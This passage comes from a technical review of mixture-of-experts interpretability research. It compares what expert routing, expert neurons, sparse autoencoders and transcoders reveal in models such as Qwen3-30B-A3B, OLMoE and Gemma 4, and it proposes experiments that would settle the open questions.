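These findings can both be true, because a probe measures whether information is present and doesn't identify which expert supplied it. All the experts that run on a token receive the same h, so if h already carries moral content, traces of it will probably appear in most of their outputs. An expert could pass on these traces and still be the main source of features about something else.

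### What an expert reads and what it writes

Lasy and colleagues measure which features of the incoming vector make the router pick an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues measure which features of the layer's output come from that expert. The same expert, such as the Java expert, can seem to serve unrelated features by the first measure and one topic by the second.

The average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on 6.25% of tokens, and Java code is almost certainly a much smaller share of ordinary text. Unless the router picks expert 50 far less often than average, most of the tokens it runs on are not Java. On those tokens, it may contribute very little, or it may write a few common features, a small part of its list. Most of the distinct features it writes could then concern Java even if most of its tokens do not.

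The feature lists differ in the same way. The ranking in *RouterInterp* favours common features, while Zhuo and colleagues sampled at random from the features on which an expert is dominant, so rare features counted as much as common ones. Their threshold for dominance also excludes features to which an expert contributes regularly but modestly, so their sample misses any unrelated features the expert serves in this way.

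The number of experts in each model could also matter. A layer of gpt-oss-20b has a quarter as many experts as a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so if the total number of micro-domains were similar, each gpt-oss-20b expert would have to cover four times as many. Lasy and colleagues cite research in which routing became easier to interpret when a model had many more experts.

The labelling instructions also differ. Zhuo and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that its short labels need not cover the long tail of less frequent words, which hides minor themes. Lasy and colleagues told their explainer to merge similar groups but to describe every distinct one. For the same expert, Zhuo's instructions would tend to produce a single theme, while Lasy's would tend to produce a list.

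Even with the nine-word limit, the labels give many of the Qwen experts more than one theme. By a rough count, 15 of the 128 labels at layer 30 join subjects with no obvious connection, such as "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics" (expert 3), "mechanical engineering specifications and botanical morphology" (expert 62), and "government safety and event handler programming" (expert 117). For these experts, the superposed hypothesis looks right on the writing side as well. The true number could be higher, since the labels omit weaker themes, and even expert 76 had about 41% of its sampled features outside its named theme.

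Lasy and colleagues argue that earlier reports of specialised experts, such as experts that run preferentially on one language, show that an expert takes part in a task, not that it does nothing else. The Java result is stronger evidence of specialisation because it describes most of the expert's own sampled features. But such figures are available for only four experts, so whether the typical expert is specialised remains disputed.

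### A test on one layer

Layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B would be the easiest place to settle this, because public SAEs already exist for both its input (from Qwen-Scope) and its output (from Zhuo and colleagues). For each of the 128 experts, a researcher could separately list the features that raise its routing margin and the features on which it is dominant.

For a fair comparison, the researcher would have to take the same number of features for each list, allow a feature to appear under several experts, and explain every feature with the same model and instructions. Clustering all the explanations together would then give two cluster counts per expert, one for each list. Shuffling the features among experts would show what count to expect by chance, and repeating the analysis with features weighted by how often they are active would show how much the result depends on rare features.

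If the routing lists were mixed and the dominance lists themed, both papers would be right about what they measured, and the router would send varied tokens to experts whose outputs mostly concern one topic. If both lists were themed, the 11 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE would probably result from those models having fewer experts or from the choice of features. If both lists were mixed, the themes in the Qwen model would come largely from the labelling, and experts 50 and 57 would be exceptions.

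The lists alone would not show whether the model needs an expert for each of its apparent uses. To test this, the researcher could block expert 50 on its non-Java tokens and compare the rise in loss with the rise from blocking another expert of similar rank on the same tokens. A clear rise would mean that expert 50 is useful outside Java. If the loss hardly changed, its selection on those tokens would be weak evidence of its purpose, and the features it writes would be a better guide.

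## Can the experts' own neurons replace a learned dictionary?

The experts' own neurons may be able to replace a learned dictionary for some purposes, but nobody has yet compared the two on the same MoE layer. There is some evidence that neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than neurons in dense models. There is also evidence that dictionaries reconstruct activations better and pick out finer concepts than neurons do, but most of it comes from dense models.

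An MoE layer already has the form of a dictionary. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, rewrite it as one very wide feed-forward layer that places all the experts' neurons side by side. If a_jn is the value of neuron n in expert j, and d_jn is that neuron's column of W_down, the layer output is

y = Σ_j Σ_n (g_j · a_jn) · d_jn

Like a feature, each neuron has an activation, g_j · a_jn, and a direction, d_jn. Neurons in experts that do not run have an activation of zero. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the routed experts have 90,112 neurons per layer, more than the 65,536 features in the per-expert dictionary of Bistras and Johnson. These neurons need no additional training, and the model already computes with them.

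Too many of the experts' neurons are active at once to use them all as features. The eight chosen experts have 5,632 neurons, nearly all with non-zero values, whereas the per-expert dictionary uses at most 32 features per token. Treating neurons as features therefore requires keeping only the few with the largest values.

### Probing single neurons

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee used k-sparse probing, which limits a classifier to k neurons, to find out how many neurons a model needs to represent a concept. For each of 58 concepts, such as a superscript in LaTeX or an import statement in code, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. Within each expert or dense layer, they ranked the neurons by how much their average value differed between examples and non-examples, then trained a linear classifier on the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64.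 A concept has a neuron largely to itself if one neuron identifies it almost as well as 64 do, and is spread across many neurons if the score recovers only with dozens.

One study compared six MoE models, including Mixtral and OLMoE, with six dense ones. For each concept, it used the best layer of each model and, in MoE models, the best expert. Expert neurons scored higher than dense neurons on nearly every concept. The gap was widest when only one neuron was used, and a single expert neuron often scored close to the best result from any number of expert neurons.

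Models with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored higher than its dense counterparts but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. Herbst and colleagues also checked whether experts do better simply because MoE models have more parameters. OLMoE scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many parameters in total and seven times as many active on each token.

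The number of places searched also differs greatly between these models:

| Model | Share of experts active | Experts or dense layers searched | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 4.7 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 | 3.7 million |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 0.35 million |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | – | 36 | 0.35 million |

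The last two columns follow from the model sizes that Herbst and colleagues list. Taking the best of 6,144 scores gives a higher result than taking the best of 36, even if the typical neuron is no cleaner. The comparison within the OLMo family has the same problem, because OLMoE has three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B and 32 times as many places to search. Mixtral has nearly as many neurons as Qwen3-30B-A3B but scores low, so the number of neurons is not the whole explanation. But among these three MoE models, the number of experts rises as routing becomes sparser, so the trend with sparsity could come from either the sparser routing or the larger number of experts.

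The choice of tokens may also favour experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, and a selective router can change the ratio of examples to non-examples. If an expert receives 900 examples of a concept and 100 non-examples, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the balanced set. If nothing corrects for this, a high score may reflect the router's selection rather than how well a neuron detects the concept. Reporting each expert's score next to that of a classifier that always answers "yes" would show how much the neuron adds.

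Even with these corrections, a good probe would show only that some neuron detects the concept. The same neuron could also respond to rare concepts outside the list of 58. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that MoE models contain many neurons dedicated to common concepts than the claim that their typical neuron is monosemantic.

### Does sparse routing reduce superposition?

A model can avoid overlapping features if it has more room for them, and routing may provide that room. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* tests this idea on toy models that compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. A dense model had all 20 dimensions in one block, while the MoE models divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts and ran 1, 2 or 5 experts at a time, respectively.

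The study measures superposition by the number of features represented per dimension. Each column of an expert's weight matrix W is one feature's vector, and its length is near 1 if the expert represents the feature fully and near 0 if it doesn't represent it at all. The sum of the squared lengths is therefore roughly the number of features represented, and dividing it by the number of dimensions gives the score. A score above 1 means superposition. The dense model had the highest score, and the score fell as the number of experts rose. The MoE models represented about as many features as they had dimensions.

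This trend is somewhat uncertain because the formula for the MoE score is ambiguous. It weights each expert by p_j, adds up the results and divides by the number of experts that run. The paper describes p_j both as the probability that the expert runs and as its average gating weight after rescaling. The probabilities add up to the number of active experts, so dividing by that number gives a proper average. The rescaled weights already add up to 1, so the division would artificially lower the scores of the 10-expert and 20-expert models by factors of 2 and 5.

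Smaller experiments with one active expert do not have this ambiguity and also found less superposition in MoE models than in dense ones. But each expert had as many dimensions as the whole dense model, so adding experts also increased the total number of dimensions.

Among the toy models, the MoE models had less superposition than the dense model but reconstructed their inputs less well, though the difference shrank as the number of experts grew. Less superposition also does not guarantee readable neurons. For example, two features stored along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so they do not interfere, but each of the two neurons responds to both.

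Some researchers build MoE models whose routed parts are meant to be readable from the start. In MoE-X, Yang and colleagues use ReLU experts, in which many neurons are exactly zero, and a router that favours the experts it predicts will have the fewest active neurons. They report lower perplexity than GPT-2, now a weak baseline, and better interpretability than SAE-based methods. In Mankash and colleagues' model, each expert writes to a single coordinate of the layer output. They had a language model describe each coordinate, then checked whether the description fitted that coordinate better than others. Their model scored 0.523, compared with 0.268 for a standard MoE model, 0.375 for a dense one and 0.489 for an SAE trained on the dense one. The standard MoE model's low score is for output coordinates, which all its experts share, so it does not contradict the claim that the neurons inside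 experts are cleaner.

### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues argue that if an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, a researcher can describe the whole expert in a sentence without describing each neuron. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B.

The router can choose an expert that contributes little, so they looked for passages where the expert contributes strongly. They scored each 32-token passage by the largest value of g_j · ‖u_j‖ among its tokens and kept the top 40 passages per expert. Gemini 3 Flash Preview read 20 of them, along with the tokens that the expert most promoted at those points, and wrote a one-sentence label. It then used the label to sort 20 new passages, ten from the same expert's top 40 and ten where other experts in the layer were active.

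Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. Since half of the test passages were positive, always answering "yes" would score 0.67. The labels describe narrow tasks more often than broad subjects. One OLMoE expert in layer 15 promotes closing brackets inside LaTeX formatting, one in layer 1 completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and one in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

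These scores describe an expert only at its most active. The 40 passages came from about 62,500, which contain two million tokens, and an average OLMoE expert runs on about 250,000 of those tokens. Lasy and colleagues wrote descriptions from an expert's strongest passages and tested them on ordinary tokens that the router sent to it. The scores were not far above those for always answering "yes". The two studies used different language models and different mixtures of positive and negative passages, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a label fitting an expert's strongest passages may not describe most of what the expert does.

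The failures support the same conclusion. A language model labeled one OLMoE expert in layer 11 as predicting the second half of common abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages it read. The expert also completed file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle". Every passage that matched the label belonged to the expert, but the label matched only 30% of the expert's passages.

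To check whether labelled experts influence the model's output, Herbst and colleagues generated new sentences from the labels alone. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each and ranked the 64 experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target word. The labelled expert usually ranked first or among the top eight. This is well above chance, since only eight experts run on each token and a randomly chosen expert would be among them an eighth of the time.

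Their control is less informative. The labelled expert did not run in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts, but a randomly chosen expert would not run in 87.5%. The test also measures the expert's contribution without removing the expert, and Ge and colleagues found that a model can often do without specialised experts.

Herbst and colleagues also use a numerical measure to argue that experts specialise in tasks rather than subjects. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the mix of word pieces each expert promotes differs from the layer's usual mix. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Finer categories almost always increase such a measure, because merging two categories can hide a difference but cannot create one. An expert specialising in law that favours some legal terms over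 others would show the same pattern, so the labels are better evidence for task specialists than these scores.

### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski searched trained transcoders for features that merely reproduce a neuron of the original layer. Finding them requires knowing which input direction a neuron responds to, and a gated neuron has two input rows, one in W_up and one in W_gate. When the neuron is strongly active, it responds roughly to the sum of the rows if its value is positive and to their difference if its value is negative. They therefore count each neuron as two features, one per sign, which write in opposite directions. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder row and decoder direction both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

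In 13 public transcoders, all for dense models, neuron features made up a small part of the dictionary but about half of the active features in late layers. They were also more reproducible than the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had 262,144 features, about 20,400 in one had a close match in the other, and 62% of these were neuron features. Many of the remaining features had stayed close to their random starting directions.

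These results suggest that many of a transcoder's other features depend on the training run rather than the model, though the conclusion depends on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU and the same number of features, 67,000 features recurred, but only 13,000 of them were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the rest.

### A transcoder on a whole MoE layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders on layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. The layer has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, each with 512 neurons, for a total of 131,584. Counting each neuron's two signs separately gives 263,168 possible neuron features, almost exactly the 262,144 features they call typical for a transcoder on a model of this size. If such a transcoder learned the layer perfectly, it could copy the neurons, and there would be little reason to train it.

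The transcoders did not come close to this.

| Starting weights | Features that match a neuron | Neurons with a matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.8% | 25.6% |
| Copied from neurons, with some noise | 30.7% | 44.0% |

The neurons that the first transcoder reproduced tended to be active on many tokens. This fits the difficulty, described earlier, of making one encoder row follow both the neuron and the router's choices. Dense layers appear easier to copy. On Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about three features per neuron matched 78% of the neurons, although this count compared only the output directions, not the encoder rows.

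Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that researchers should avoid transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders on MoE models. The threshold seems reasonable, but whether it rules out transcoders depends on the researcher's budget. Four features per neuron would require about 526,000 features at this layer. Zhuo and colleagues have already trained dictionaries with about a million features, more than ten per neuron, on layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Those were SAEs, but scoring the features of a transcoder of the same size takes the same resources.

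It is also unclear what the other 84% of the first transcoder's features do. Some may be by-products of training, while others may combine several neurons into a more readable feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the reconstruction quality of neurons and transcoders only for dense models. Their MoE experiment therefore shows that the transcoder fails to recover the neurons, but not that the neurons would describe the layer better.

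### Detecting word pairs

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether neurons can represent very specific concepts. They took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and for each pair found the single neuron or feature in the model's first six layers that best detected it. They then found the passage of web text that most activated that neuron or feature and checked whether it contained the pair.

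| Model | Units | Pair found in the strongest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (dense) | neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (dense) | public transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | plain TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | transcoder trained to work at several widths | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (MoE) | neurons of the routed experts | 20.1% |

Gemma 4's routed neurons did far better than the neurons of either dense model and about as well as one of the transcoders for Qwen3-4B. A second set of neurons from Gemma 4, probably those of the shared expert, found the pair in only 0.9% of cases, so the model's overall size does not seem to explain the routed neurons' better results.

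The number of neurons is probably part of the reason. Each layer of Gemma 4 has about nine times as many routed neurons as a layer of Gemma 3 4B has neurons, so one of them is more likely to respond to "social security". If so, routing helps mainly by making so many neurons computationally practical. The comparison also lacks a dictionary trained on Gemma 4. The 75.6% figure comes from a different model, and the Qwen3-4B results show that the training method alone can change a transcoder's rate by a factor of eight.

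Neurons may also give compact explanations of what an MoE layer does on a particular prompt. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how neurons in Gemma 4 influenced its predictions on 23 short prompts, and found that in a typical layer two routed experts accounted for more than half of all the routed experts' influence. In a few prompts they inspected by hand in two Qwen MoE models, one expert dominated many layers, and its important neurons had similar themes. They consider these observations preliminary.

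### The case for dictionaries

Dictionaries reconstruct activations better than neurons do, at least in dense models. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than the variance of the output, so predicting the average would have been better. They suspect the cause is a normalisation step after the layer. Cancellation between neurons could have a similar effect. Suppose one neuron writes (10, 0) and another writes (−9, 0), so the true output is (1, 0). Keeping only the larger term gives (10, 0), and the squared error is 81 times the squared length of the output. A dictionary can avoid this by learning one feature that writes (1, 0).

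A trained linear map on the output of the kept neurons repaired part of the damage. With this map, replacing the layer with its top neurons disturbed the model's predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder, even though the transcoder still reconstructed the output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore matter little to later layers. The neurons could reasonably be the better choice for studying what drives the model's predictions, but the transcoder is better for accounting for the whole activation.

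Neurons are also harder to interpret outside their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages for each of two units and asked which unit a new passage belonged to. With passages from the top of the activation range, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. With passages from the whole range, the neurons' results fell noticeably more than the features' did. For example, one neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B responds to "red" but also to "transparent". No single neuron represented "red" cleanly, but a transcoder for the same layer had two features whose strongest passages all concerned it. The direction of each feature was close to a weighted sum of four neurons.

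All of this evidence on reconstruction and weaker activations comes from dense models. Experts' neurons might be less polysemantic across their whole activation range, as *The Expert Strikes Back* would suggest, but its probes do not test this directly. Repeating the passage-sorting test on Gemma 4's routed neurons would be a direct test.

### The missing comparison

The per-expert dictionary has no neuron baseline, although one would be cheap to add. Bistras and Johnson allow four active features for each chosen expert. The equivalent for neurons is to keep the four largest terms of each expert's output:

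û_j = Σ_n a_jn · d_jn + c_j, with n running over the four neurons with the largest |a_jn| · ‖d_jn‖

The constant c_j is the average of the omitted terms, which can be computed on training text. The resulting approximation has as many active units as the per-expert dictionary, is available for the same layer of Gemma 4, and can be evaluated with the same score, so it can be compared directly with the SAEs (0.518) and the transcoders (0.432).

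The transcoder is the more relevant comparison for the neurons, because both describe how the expert computes its output from h. The neurons will probably explain less variance, since training chooses the transcoder's directions to minimise reconstruction error. If the neurons came close to 0.432, there would be little reason to train the transcoder for reconstruction alone. If they scored near zero, the case for learned features in MoE models would be much stronger than existing evidence makes it.

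Each expert has 704 neurons, and copying them would take 1,408 features, one for each sign of each neuron. The per-expert banks have only 512 features, so they could not copy the neurons even if that were the best solution. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four features per neuron, which would mean 2,816 per bank, but a bank with 1,408 could start as an exact copy of the expert's neurons. Training it from there would show how far the features move from the neurons and how much the reconstruction improves as they do.

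In dense models, neurons outperformed transcoders only on the model's predictions, so a full comparison would also include a splicing test and then test the labels of neurons and features on passages from the full activation range.
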